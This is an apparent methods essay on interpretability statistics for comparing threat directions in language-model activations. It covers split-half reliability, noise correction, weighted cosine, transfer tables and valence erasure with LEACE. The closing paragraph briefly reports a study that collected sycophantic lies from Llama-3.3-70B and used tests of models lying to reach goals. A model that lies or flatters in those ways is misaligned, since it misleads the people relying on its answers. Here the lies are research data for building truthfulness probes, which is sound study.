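Split-half reliability measures how much a direction depends on the particular sentences used to estimate it. The experimenter randomly divides the scenes into two halves, estimates d(person) from each half and takes the cosine between the two estimates. The experimenter repeats this for 100 random divisions, averages the cosines, and then does the same for object danger. Both members of a matched pair, and all paraphrases of the same scene, have to stay in the same half.

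A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the direction is stable. In the same small Gemma 4 model, Said and colleagues found a split-half cosine of only 0.10 for Yoruba, yet a probe at that layer classified 62.5% of new messages correctly. Even a stable direction can track something other than sentiment. In the AfroLlama model, the Yoruba sentiment direction at layer 2 had a split-half cosine of 0.94, but it was almost identical to a direction for sentence length (an overlap of 0.997). Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where the overlap with length was 0.15 or more.

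Split-half figures also help show whether a cosine between two properties is high or low. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) estimated directions for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model, using recordings from ten people. When the directions came from different speakers, the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60, almost as high as the 0.65 between two estimates of anger. Even a cosine close to 1 can hide a real difference. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compared a refusal direction before and after compressing a model's weights to four bits and found a cosine of 0.965. Estimates from separate halves of the data within the compressed model had an average cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so compression had probably changed the direction.

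Varshney also gives a formula for the agreement to expect. If there are n sentences in each group before the split, and the group averages differ by g standard deviations per entry (as a root mean square), then

expected split-half cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4 / (ng²))

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, g was between 0.84 and 1.57. The formula gave cosines of 0.978–0.994, within 0.001 of the measured values. The harmful and harmless prompts came from two very different collections, whereas matched threat sentences share most of their words, so g will probably be much smaller for them. If g were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, 200 sentences per group would give a split-half cosine of 0.67, and reaching 0.90 would take 900 per group. The cosine may be higher for matched pairs, because the formula treats the two groups as independent and so ignores the noise that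 cancels within pairs.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, directions estimated from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with those estimated from 500 pairs for most of 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. But the 150 pairs were part of the 500, which raises the cosine. If the noise is independent across pairs, 0.95 corresponds to only about 0.86 between directions estimated from two separate sets of 150.

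### Correcting the cosine for noise

Noise makes two directions look less alike than they are. Each estimate is the true direction d plus an error e. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. The split-half cosine is then approximately

r = |d|² / (|d|² + E)

where E is the average squared length of the error in one half of the data. Using all the data cuts E in half, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the full-sample direction:

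R = 2r / (1 + r)

The errors make both vectors longer but, on average, do not change their dot product. The observed cosine is therefore the true cosine multiplied by √(R(person) × R(object)), and dividing by that factor corrects it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observed cosine between d(person) and d(object) is 0.30, and that the split-half cosines are 0.5 for person threat and 0.6 for object danger. The Spearman–Brown formula gives full-sample reliabilities of 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.667 and 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75. The corrected cosine is then 0.30 / √(0.667 × 0.75), or about 0.42. Without the Spearman–Brown step it would be 0.55, which is too high because half-sample estimates are noisier than the full-sample estimates being corrected. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) omits this step when correcting correlations, and therefore treats the result as a diagnostic, not a calibrated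 estimate.

The same formula can show that a low similarity is not just due to noise. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines whether irrelevant context affects different models on the same questions. On one benchmark, noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22, so the near-zero correlations between models reflected a real lack of overlap. Very unreliable measurements can't support this conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* classes effects with a split-half reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable. If a threat direction were that unstable, even a very low cosine would be weak evidence for separate signals.

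The correction assumes that the errors in d(person) and d(object) are independent, which fails when the two directions are estimated from shared material. Said and colleagues translated Hausa messages into English and back, then compared the sentiment directions from the original and the returned text. In one model, noise should have limited the cosine to about 0.81 even if the true directions were identical, but the observed value was 0.89. The correction would raise this to 1.09, which is impossible for a cosine. This probably happened because both versions had the same topics and much of the same content, which made their errors similar.

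The threat set has the same weakness if scenes such as the ferry and the garage each supply sentences about both people and objects. One remedy is to estimate d(person) from half of the scenes and d(object) from the other half, then average the cosine between them over many such splits. Because each direction now comes from half of the scenes, the correction should use the split-half cosines directly, without the Spearman–Brown step.

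### Why each kind of threat needs its own safe sentences

It would save work to write a single set of safe sentences and subtract its average from both threatening averages:

d(person) = mean(hostile people) − mean(safe)

d(object) = mean(dangerous things) − mean(safe)

Subtracting the same safe average from both threat averages makes the two directions more similar, because any peculiarity of the safe average enters both with the same sign. Suppose the model has no threat signal, and the three groups are equally large random samples from one population. Each average has an independent error with an expected squared length of V. Each difference then has a squared length of about 2V, and the shared safe average contributes about V to their dot product. The expected cosine is therefore about V / 2V, or 0.5, however many sentences there are.

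If there is a real threat signal, more data makes this random error less important, but it does not remove systematic differences between the threatening and safe sentences. If the safe sentences are mostly about gardening, for example, both directions will partly point away from gardening. A shared set of safe sentences also can't match both people and objects. If it describes only objects, d(person) will include the difference between people and objects as well as the difference between hostile and harmless.

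Separate controls for people and things avoid these problems. With no threat signal, the four averages have independent errors and the expected cosine between the two directions is 0. This works only if the two control sets share no peculiarity, so the same writers should produce the threatening and safe sentences, in the same style. If an experimenter has only one pool of safe sentences, splitting it at random between the two directions removes the shared random error, but any peculiarity of the pool, such as sentences about gardening, still affects both directions.

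Published work often uses shared baselines. Kuli computes every emotion direction by subtracting the average for neutral speech. Estimating the directions from separate groups of speakers removed about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions. Kuli attributes that third to shared voices, but some of the drop may have come from no longer sharing neutral recordings. In *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill*, the probes for the two types of risk also used the same safe examples, which would tend to make the types look more alike. The random divisions used those safe examples too, so the comparison between 76 and 60 degrees is still fair.

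## Measuring how far the directions overlap

The cosine between d(person) and d(object) should be compared with the cosine expected from unrelated directions. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions. The standard deviation is about 0.016 for a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions and 0.011 for one with 8,192. By this formula, a cosine of 0.08 in the smaller model is about five standard deviations above chance.

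The formula assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere, which makes the chance level too low for real activations. The truthfulness data from Ying and colleagues, for example, effectively filled fewer than 100 dimensions. If two unrelated differences of means both lie mostly within the same 100 dimensions, their cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a cosine of 0.08 could easily arise by chance.

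An experimenter can measure the chance level directly by randomly choosing which sentence in each matched pair to label as threatening, estimating both directions from these labels, and taking the cosine between them. Repeating this a thousand times with new random labels shows how far the cosine strays from 0 for this model and these sentences when the labels carry no information about threat.

Even a cosine far above chance is weak evidence that a model represents threatening people and dangerous objects in the same way. The square of the cosine is the fraction of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.08 means an overlap of 0.6%. With enough sentences, an overlap that small can be statistically significant and still make no practical difference. The overlap may also come from valence (how positive or negative the sentences are) rather than danger.

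### Why a low cosine is weak evidence of separation

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested five small models that answer questions about images, one of them in two versions. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images in which only one thing varied, such as whether a pedestrian was walking left or right. They made two sets for each of four concepts. For orientation, one set showed pedestrians and the other showed bicycles. They trained a separate probe on each set and compared the probes' weights.

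Probes for the same concept were generally more alike than probes for different concepts, but the cosine between the two orientation probes was at most 0.20 in every model. The compared weights had 2,048 entries each, so 0.20 is about nine times the standard deviation from the 1/√D formula. That is still low for two probes that should have detected the same thing.

The figure is more likely to mean that the probes failed to find orientation than that the models encode the orientation of people and of bicycles separately. The probes classified the images poorly, and steering along them did not have the expected effect on the models' descriptions. InternVL3.5, one of the models, provides better evidence of separate encoding. Its probes for the presence of a pedestrian and of a traffic barrel both worked well, yet they were much less similar than in the other models. Theodoridis and colleagues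 speculate that InternVL3.5 encodes which object is there more than whether something is there. A low cosine between two threat directions is therefore informative only if each direction separates its own held-out sentences well.

Directions can also diverge without any obvious loss of transfer. Tsatsos measured rotations of up to 35 degrees between existing models and new ones trained from them, yet probes from the existing models had similar AUROCs on the new ones.

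Comparing kitchen hazards with road hazards is as useful for interpreting cosines as it is for interpreting transfer. A cosine of 0.4 between the directions for threatening people and dangerous objects is high if the kitchen and road directions have a cosine of only 0.5, but low if theirs is 0.9. The cosine between the object-danger direction and an unrelated one, such as past versus present tense, is also a useful comparison.

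### Weighting the cosine by how much activations vary

Ordinary cosine similarity gives full weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this:

weighted cosine(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Here u and v are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations for the sentences used to compare the probes.

Each probe gives every sentence a score, and the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The formula's numerator is their covariance, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If the weighted cosine is 1, the probes rank the sentences identically, even if their weights look very different.

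Two invented examples show how far the ordinary and weighted cosines can diverge. Suppose that activations have three entries, which vary independently with variances of 100, 1 and 1. The person probe has weights (1, 3, 0) and the object probe has weights (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 1/10, or 0.10. But the first entry varies so much that it dominates both scores:

weighted cosine = (100 × 1 × 1) / (100 × 1² + 1 × 3²) = 100/109 = 0.92

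The error can also go the other way. Suppose that there are two entries, with variances of 100 and 1, and that the probes have weights (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1). The large second weight makes them look almost the same, with an ordinary cosine of 0.92. In the entry that varies most, however, they have opposite signs:

weighted cosine = (100 × 0.2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 1 × 1) / (100 × 0.2² + 1 × 1²) = −3/5 = −0.60

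Sentences that score high on one of these probes tend to score low on the other.

Despite its name, the weighted cosine uses Σ itself, because it compares probe weights rather than points. Mahalanobis *distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two points are, uses the inverse of Σ. The weighted cosine is meant for probes from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis. The ordinary cosine can be kept for differences of means, because a difference of means is a movement between points and the weighted cosine would overweight the entries that vary most.

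There are also two weighted cosines to report, which can differ because each takes Σ from the sentences its probe is tested on. Those sentences are about things for the person probe and about people for the object probe.

### How well it predicts transfer

The truthfulness study was the first to report that the weighted cosine predicts transfer. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested the finding more widely and derived it mathematically. They used three models and 24 datasets, grouped into ten on truthfulness, six on gender and eight on general language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other datasets in the same group. They used half of each target dataset to obtain the covariance matrix and the reference probe, and the other half to measure the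 AUROC.

The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in transfer AUROC that a straight line in each cosine accounts for.

| Model and type of data | Weighted cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
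| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The figures for Llama-3.3-70B come from layer 33. At layers 20, 50 and 65, the weighted cosine did equally well on truthfulness, with R² between 0.963 and 0.990.

Dividing each entry by its standard deviation is not an adequate substitute for using the full covariance matrix. When Ying and colleagues used only the variance of each entry, ignoring how entries vary together, R² fell from 0.980 to 0.438 on truthfulness and from 0.936 to 0.002 on the general tasks. A full covariance matrix is difficult to estimate from a few hundred sentences, and the usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. One common form of shrinkage left R² almost unchanged in their data.

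### Why the relation is almost a straight line

The derivation begins with the separation s, which is the gap between a probe's average scores for threatening and safe sentences, measured in within-group standard deviations. Suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. If someone draws one threatening and one safe sentence at random, the difference between their scores has an average of s and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

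AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The next step splits the total covariance into two parts. With equal numbers of threatening and safe sentences,

Σ = S + ¼δδᵀ

where S is the within-group covariance and δ is the difference between the group averages. Among all possible probes, the one from linear discriminant analysis, S⁻¹δ, has the largest separation, which we can call z. Putting it into the weighted cosine as the reference, alongside any other probe with separation s, gives

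weighted cosine = (s / z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When z is very large, the formula simplifies to

weighted cosine = s / √(4 + s²)

Both the AUROC and the weighted cosine are now S-shaped functions of s, rising steadily near s = 0 and levelling off at the extremes. When they are plotted against each other, their bends nearly cancel, giving an almost straight line with a slope of 1/√π (about 0.56) at its centre.

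Solving the last formula for s gives s = 2m / √(1 − m²), where m is the weighted cosine. If m is 0.5, then s = 1 / √0.75 = 1.15, and the AUROC is Φ(0.82) = 0.79.

| Weighted cosine | Separation s | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −1.50 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 2.67 | 0.97 |

The theory also explains the three-dimensional example from the start, in which general caution was common to both kinds of threat. The ordinary cosine there was 0.36, but the person probe had an AUROC of about 0.90 on things. The probe's separation on things is s = 1.8, and the best possible separation is z = 5, which gives a weighted cosine of 0.72. The ordinary cosine does not account for the extra variance in the caution entry that arises because some of the things are dangerous and others are not.

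To calculate the weighted cosine between the person probe and the object probe, an experimenter needs labelled sentences about objects, and can just as easily use those sentences to measure transfer directly. The two results are nearly the same measurement on different scales, so a paper that reports a weighted cosine of 0.5 and a transfer AUROC of 0.79 has only one piece of evidence for sharing. The weighted cosine can still help explain why transfer is good when the ordinary cosine is low, by showing that the probes disagree in dimensions that hardly affect the scores.

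### Where the relation fails

Ying and colleagues identify four conditions under which the straight line breaks down, and they tested each one.

| Condition | Effect | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group covariance replaces total covariance | The line becomes an S-shaped curve | 0.83 (real activations) |
| A difference of means serves as the reference probe | The reference is far from the best direction | 0.79 (real activations) |
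| Threatening and safe items are poorly separated | Each dataset has its own slope | 0.67 (simulation) |
| One group is much larger than the other | The slope becomes steeper | 0.84 (simulation) |

With a threat set, the experimenter can easily avoid three of these by using the total covariance, fitting the reference probe by logistic regression, and writing as many safe sentences as threatening ones. The assumption of bell-shaped scores seems to matter less, because the line stayed nearly straight in simulations that violated it.

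Poor separation is harder to avoid, since carefully matched sentences are meant to be difficult. The probe for physical hazards in *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* had an AUROC of 0.718 on new combinations of objects and places, which corresponds to a separation of only 0.82. If no linear probe could do much better on those sentences, a person probe with a weighted cosine of 0.5 would have a predicted AUROC of 0.61. The large-separation table gives 0.79, which would greatly overstate transfer, so the full formula with z is needed.

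Ying and colleagues report separations above 20 for all their datasets, but they calculated them on the same half of the data they used to train the reference probes. With thousands of dimensions, a probe can easily separate nearly any two groups in the data it was trained on. They also report that every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, which requires a separation of only about 2.3. The true separations are therefore probably much smaller than 20, and the z for a threat set should come from held-out scenes.

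### The two-way transfer table

Transfer has to be measured both from people to objects and from objects to people, then compared with how well each probe does on its own kind of threat. Neuroscientists use the same design on brain scans. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan et al., 2015) describes it as a test for abstraction, in which a classifier learns from brain activity in one context and is then tested in another. For the two threat probes, the results form a table with four cells, shown here with invented values.

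| AUROC on held-out scenes | Tested on people | Tested on things |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on people | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Trained on things | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The useful comparisons are within columns, because both probes in a column are tested on the same sentences. Comparing 0.94 with 0.62 in the top row would not separate poor transfer from the difficulty of the sentences about objects, on which even the object probe scores only 0.76.

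AUROC suits this table better than accuracy, which depends on the threshold above which a sentence counts as threatening. Tsatsos found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful in an independent set of prompts. A direction may rank sentences from a new dataset well even when the old threshold classifies nearly all of them the same way.

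In this example, the model has only two relevant dimensions, general caution and ill will, each with a standard deviation of 1 within groups. Dangerous things differ from safe ones by (1, 0), and hostile people differ from harmless ones by (1, 2). Transfer is 0.76 from things to people but 0.62 from people to things. The object probe measures only caution, which separates people as well as it separates things. The person probe gives most of its weight to ill will, which only adds noise when the sentences are about things. The higher score therefore need not mean that the object probe has found something more general.

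Dividing each separation by the best one available for the same sentences removes the asymmetry. The object probe has a separation of 1.00 out of a possible 2.24 on people, and the person probe has a separation of 0.45 out of a possible 1.00 on things. Both ratios are 0.45. To calculate the ratios from the table, the experimenter converts each AUROC into a separation, s = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and divides the transfer value by the within-kind value in the same column. The two ratios should agree, apart from errors in estimating the probes, if each within-kind probe is close to the best possible and the activations vary in the same pattern around their group averages.

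Noise can also make a classifier transfer better in one direction than the other, even when the two signals are identical. van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated brain scans with 900 measuring points, of which 392 responded differently to two conditions. They generated two datasets with the same underlying pattern but different amounts of noise, each with 16 trials per condition. Classifiers were more accurate when trained on the noisier dataset and tested on the cleaner one than the other way round. When one dataset was very noisy and the other fairly clean, the gap in accuracy exceeded 10 percentage points. This is probably because noise in the training data partly averages out across trials, whereas noise in the test data affects every trial the classifier judges.

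The simulations also produced asymmetric transfer when the informative points in one dataset were a subset of those in the other, even with equal noise. In an earlier study that van den Hurk and Op de Beeck discuss, classifiers trained to identify numbers from brain responses to digits also worked on responses to groups of dots, but classifiers trained on responses to dots didn't work on responses to digits. The experimenters took this as evidence that only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also respond to digits. But a difference in noise could produce the same asymmetry, so the asymmetry alone doesn't show that the neurons overlap in this way.

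For threat, the ratios help distinguish these explanations. If the two signals are the same and only the noise differs, both ratios should approach 1 as the number of training sentences grows. If the model represents object danger using only part of what it uses for person threat, the ratios should level off below 1, as they do at 0.45 in the example. An experimenter can also drop some of the easier sentences about people until the two within-kind scores match, then check whether transfer still works better in one direction than the other.

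In published work on related questions, a probe trained on one kind of risk can detect a second kind much better than a probe trained on the second detects the first. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* reports that in Qwen2.5-3B, a probe for textual risk detected 19.8% of physical risks, while a probe for physical risk detected 68.1% of textual ones. These rates were measured at a fixed threshold, and the results table lists no false alarms for either probe. The thresholds may therefore have been so strict that the rates understate how well the directions ranked the tasks by risk.

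### What a random split can reject

A random-split null tests whether the distinction between people and things makes any difference to the model's activations. The experimenter pools the matched pairs about people and about things, keeping each threatening sentence with its safe twin, then splits the pairs at random into two groups of the original sizes, estimates a direction from each group and records the cosine between them. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of cosines. If the kind of threat makes no difference, the real division into people and things is as arbitrary as the random ones, and its cosine should fall inside that range. If its cosine is below almost all the random ones, the experimenter can reject the hypothesis that the two kinds form a single class.

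*When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* used this logic to compare 76 degrees with 60 degrees. None of its 200 random divisions produced an angle as large as the real one. Counting those divisions can support a p-value of about 1/201, or 0.005. The paper's figure of less than 0.0001 depends on also assuming that the random angles follow a bell curve far into its tail.

Rejecting a single class doesn't show how much the two kinds share. In the example with three dimensions, a random mixture of (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) gives a difference of about (3, 2, 2) in both groups, so with plenty of data the random cosines approach 1. The real cosine stays at 0.36, so the test clearly rejects a single class, even though the person probe transfers well to things. With that much data, the test would also reject a single class if the real cosine were 0.95. The number of standard deviations between the real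 cosine and the random ones shows how certain the difference is, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference, because it grows as added sentences narrow the range of random cosines.

The test can also reject a single class because of a difference that has nothing to do with threat. If the sentences about people are longer, or come from crime stories, the division between people and things will stand out for that reason. In *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill*, a list of 25 keywords sorted the unsafe tasks into textual and physical ones, so the two groups were bound to differ in vocabulary. As a control, the experimenter can run the same test on kitchen hazards and road hazards. It will probably reject a single class there too, and the experimenter can then check whether the gap between people and things is larger.

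Coin tosses within pairs show what cosine to expect if the directions are unrelated, and random splits show what to expect if they are the same. Most realistic answers lie between these extremes, so an estimate of the cosine with an interval around it is more informative than either p-value. The experimenter can get this interval by repeatedly resampling whole scenes.

### When a threat occupies several dimensions

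A single direction may not capture either kind of threat. A model could represent murderous, thieving and deceitful people along different directions, and likewise heat, heights and poison. In the truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues extracted five mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements across all their domains. If threat is similar, d(person) and d(object) are averages over several directions, and the cosine between them can be low even if both averages include one of the same directions.

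Principal angles compare whole sets of directions. The experimenter estimates several directions for each kind of threat, for example one for each variety of hostile person and one for each variety of hazard. Each set spans a subspace, which is a flat region such as a plane. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to all those already chosen. A floor and a wall meet along a line, so their first principal angle is 0 degrees and their second is 90 degrees.

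To calculate the angles, the experimenter replaces each set of directions with perpendicular arrows of length 1 that span the same subspace. The arrows for one set form the columns of a matrix A, and the arrows for the other form the columns of a matrix B. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB, which standard numerical software can compute.

Suppose that person threat occupies the plane of the first two dimensions, with average direction (1, 3, 0), and object danger occupies the plane of the first and third, with average direction (1, 0, 3). The cosine between the two average directions is 0.10, but the cosines of the principal angles between the planes are 1 and 0. The planes share one dimension fully, and each also has a dimension of its own. A common part with separate additions would produce this pattern.

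Chance overlap is a bigger problem for subspaces than for single directions, because the first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. For two random five-dimensional subspaces, the largest cosine is typically around 0.06 in 4,096 dimensions, but around 0.35 if the activations effectively fill only 100 dimensions. The coin-toss procedure gives the right chance level for this measure too. The subspaces should exclude unstable directions, because each one adds an arbitrary dimension.

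Two kinds of threat can also lie along different directions in the same plane. If hostile people lie along (1, 1) and dangerous things along (1, −1), both principal angles are 0 degrees, but a probe for either kind would be useless for the other, so principal angles can't replace the transfer table.

### Which numbers to report together

A report on the two threat directions should give the full transfer table, both weighted cosines, and the ordinary cosine between the differences of means with its split-half reliabilities. It should also give the chance level from coin tosses, the range from random splits, and the same measures for two varieties of object danger. If either kind of threat has more than one stable direction, the report should include the principal angles.

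A set of invented results shows how the numbers work together.

| Measure | People and things | Kitchen and road hazards | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine, corrected for noise | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0, give or take 0.10 |
| Weighted cosine | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0 |
| AUROC within each kind | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Transfer AUROC | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Each probe works well on its own kind of threat, so weak probes can't explain the lower transfer between people and objects. The cosine of 0.42 is about four standard deviations above chance, so the two directions are probably related. But it is well below the 0.80 for kitchen and road hazards, so a change of topic probably doesn't explain the whole difference. These results would favour a shared component plus a separate one for each kind of threat, though the shared component could represent unpleasantness rather than danger.

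## Removing what all bad things have in common

The main alternative explanation to a shared danger signal is that d(person) and d(object) overlap only because both contain some general badness (valence) and emotional intensity (arousal). This overlap would produce much the same cosines and transfer scores as a shared danger signal.

Two more studies of emotion directions suggest that models represent both valence and arousal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the main axis of variation among a model's emotion directions correlated at 0.89 with the model's own ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) uses human ratings instead and reports correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal in a Gemma model.

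### Subtracting a valence direction

To test the rival explanation, an experimenter can estimate a valence direction v, remove from d(person) and d(object) whatever lies along v, and take the cosine between the remainders. This partial cosine depends only on three ordinary cosines. With p for d(person) and o for d(object),

partial cosine = (cos(p, o) − cos(p, v) × cos(o, v)) / √((1 − cos²(p, v)) × (1 − cos²(o, v)))

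Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threat directions have a cosine of 0.50 with each other, and cosines of 0.7 and 0.6 with the valence direction. Valence alone would then produce an overlap of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and

partial cosine = (0.50 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.08 / 0.571 = 0.14

Most of the overlap came from valence. If the cosines with valence had been only 0.3 and 0.2, the partial cosine would have been 0.47, and valence would have explained very little of the overlap.

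Removing a noisy estimate of the valence direction leaves some valence in the threat directions. If v has a reliability of 0.8 in the first example, its measured cosines with the threat directions shrink to 0.63 and 0.54, and the partial cosine is 0.25 instead of 0.14. An experimenter could mistake the difference for a danger signal, and so needs to correct all three cosines for noise before using the formula.

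The choice of sentences for v matters even more. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a valence direction from 56 passages for each of four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). This method needs changing for the threat question. Dread is a response to danger and relief often follows it, so the direction probably contains danger as well as badness. Grief, boredom and disappointment would be better negative states. Estimating v from two sets of texts would also help, since van der Ben and colleagues found that stories generated by Gemma gave cleaner valence directions than those generated by Apertus, whichever of the two models processed them.

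Models may represent good and bad as two separate signals rather than as opposite ends of one axis. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that models process negative valence in earlier layers than positive valence, though the paper also offers a simpler explanation, that words such as "rejected" and "denied" are easier to detect from the surface of the text. If there are two signals, a single good-minus-bad direction blends them, and removing it may leave some badness in place. A safer procedure is to estimate one direction from bad and neutral sentences and another from good and neutral ones, then remove both.

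The experimenter must also remove arousal. In the Gemma replication, the second axis of variation matched arousal when the analysis included all 171 emotions but not when it included only the 45 with human ratings. Because that axis depends on the list of emotions, the experimenter should estimate arousal directly, by subtracting the model's representations of calm harmless sentences from its representations of agitated harmless ones.

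### When the valence direction contains danger

Removing too much is as serious a mistake as removing too little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has separate dimensions for unpleasantness, danger, ill will and physical hazard. Hostile people differ from harmless ones by (2, 2, 2, 0), and dangerous things differ from safe ones by (2, 2, 0, 2), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.67. A valence direction estimated from passages about bereavements and stained shirts is (1, 0, 0, 0). Removing it leaves a partial cosine of 0.50, all of it due to danger. But a valence direction estimated from passages that are as dangerous as they are unpleasant is (1, 1, 0, 0). Removing that direction reduces the partial cosine to 0, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model has no general danger signal.

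The same problem arises with document embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole documents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removes information about language from these embeddings, which makes it easier to match summaries of the same Swiss court case in different languages. But the paper warns that the procedure may also delete useful information, and that the matching test would not reveal the loss.

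*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents SPLICE, a method that removes one concept from the activations while preserving their covariance with a second label. SPLICE would defeat the present test because, when there are two groups, the difference of means is proportional to the covariance with the label. If the experimenter set SPLICE to preserve both threat labels while removing valence, d(person) and d(object) would stay exactly as they were, along with any overlap that valence had caused. SPLICE may well be useful for building a threat detector that ignores valence.

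The unpleasant but harmless sentences, such as those about the widower and the ruined photographs, provide a more direct test. The experimenter adds the two threat directions, each scaled to length 1, and scores held-out sentences along the sum. It helps to include some pleasant scenes with a real danger, such as a charming host who has poisoned the wine, or a warm bath with an electric heater balanced on its edge. The scores below are invented.

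| Held-out sentences | Score if the shared part is badness | Score if the shared part is danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Unpleasant and harmless | 1 | 0 |
| Pleasant and dangerous | 0 | 1 |
| Unpleasant and dangerous | 1 | 1 |

Real scores will probably fall between the two columns. The message in which a user has taken Tylenol and feels great belongs in the third row. Activation along the "terrified" direction rose with the dose in that message, which counts against an account based purely on the mood of the text.

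### Erasing valence from the activations

The partial cosine adjusts two directions and leaves the activations alone. Concept erasure changes the activations themselves, so the experimenter can train new probes and see what they still detect. The older of two common methods is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). To remove valence, the experimenter

1. trains a probe to tell pleasant from unpleasant sentences, none of which involves a threat;
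2. removes every activation's component along the probe's weights, as in ablation;
3. trains a new probe on the altered activations, which has to find valence along some other direction;
4. repeats the process until a new probe does no better than guessing.

Each round removes a whole dimension, including anything else the model represents along it, and valence may take many rounds to disappear.

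Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have different average activations. Making the averages equal is therefore enough to defeat every linear classifier, and with two groups this requires removing only one dimension. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance. It first "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then projects out the direction along which the group averages differ, and finally reverses the rescaling.

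For two groups of equal size, the three steps amount to a single formula:

x′ = x − δ × (w · (x − μ)) / (w · δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here x and x′ are the same activation before and after erasure, δ is the difference between the pleasant and unpleasant averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector w has the same direction as the probe from linear discriminant analysis, though its length may differ. LEACE thus measures valence with the probe and subtracts it along the difference of means, whereas INLP uses a single direction for both steps.

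The earlier example with two correlated entries shows why LEACE changes the vectors less than projecting out the difference of means. Suppose the first entry responds to valence instead of threat, and both entries still rise with the amount of action in a sentence. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), would set the first entry to 0 for every sentence. With a correlation of 0.8, w is proportional to (1, −0.8), and LEACE instead replaces the first entry with 0.8 times the second (if both are measured from their averages). The new first entry still rises with action but contains no linear information about valence.

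LEACE guarantees erasure only against linear classifiers, and strictly only on the data used to fit the eraser, so the experimenter should confirm that a linear classifier can't detect valence in new sentences either. The experimenter can then estimate both threat directions again and repeat the two-way transfer table. If transfer remains well above chance, linear information about valence can't fully explain it. Erasing an unrelated label, such as past versus present tense, shows how much the erasure procedure itself reduces transfer.

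### Using the truthfulness study as a model

Erasure can also separate what several kinds of threat have in common from what is specific to each. Ying and colleagues did this for truth, and their study is the best available template for the threat experiment. They had Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 true and false statements for each of four kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional), and took 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then repeated them with the biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer, which happened 8.5% of the time. They also used three published tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, including one about insider trading.

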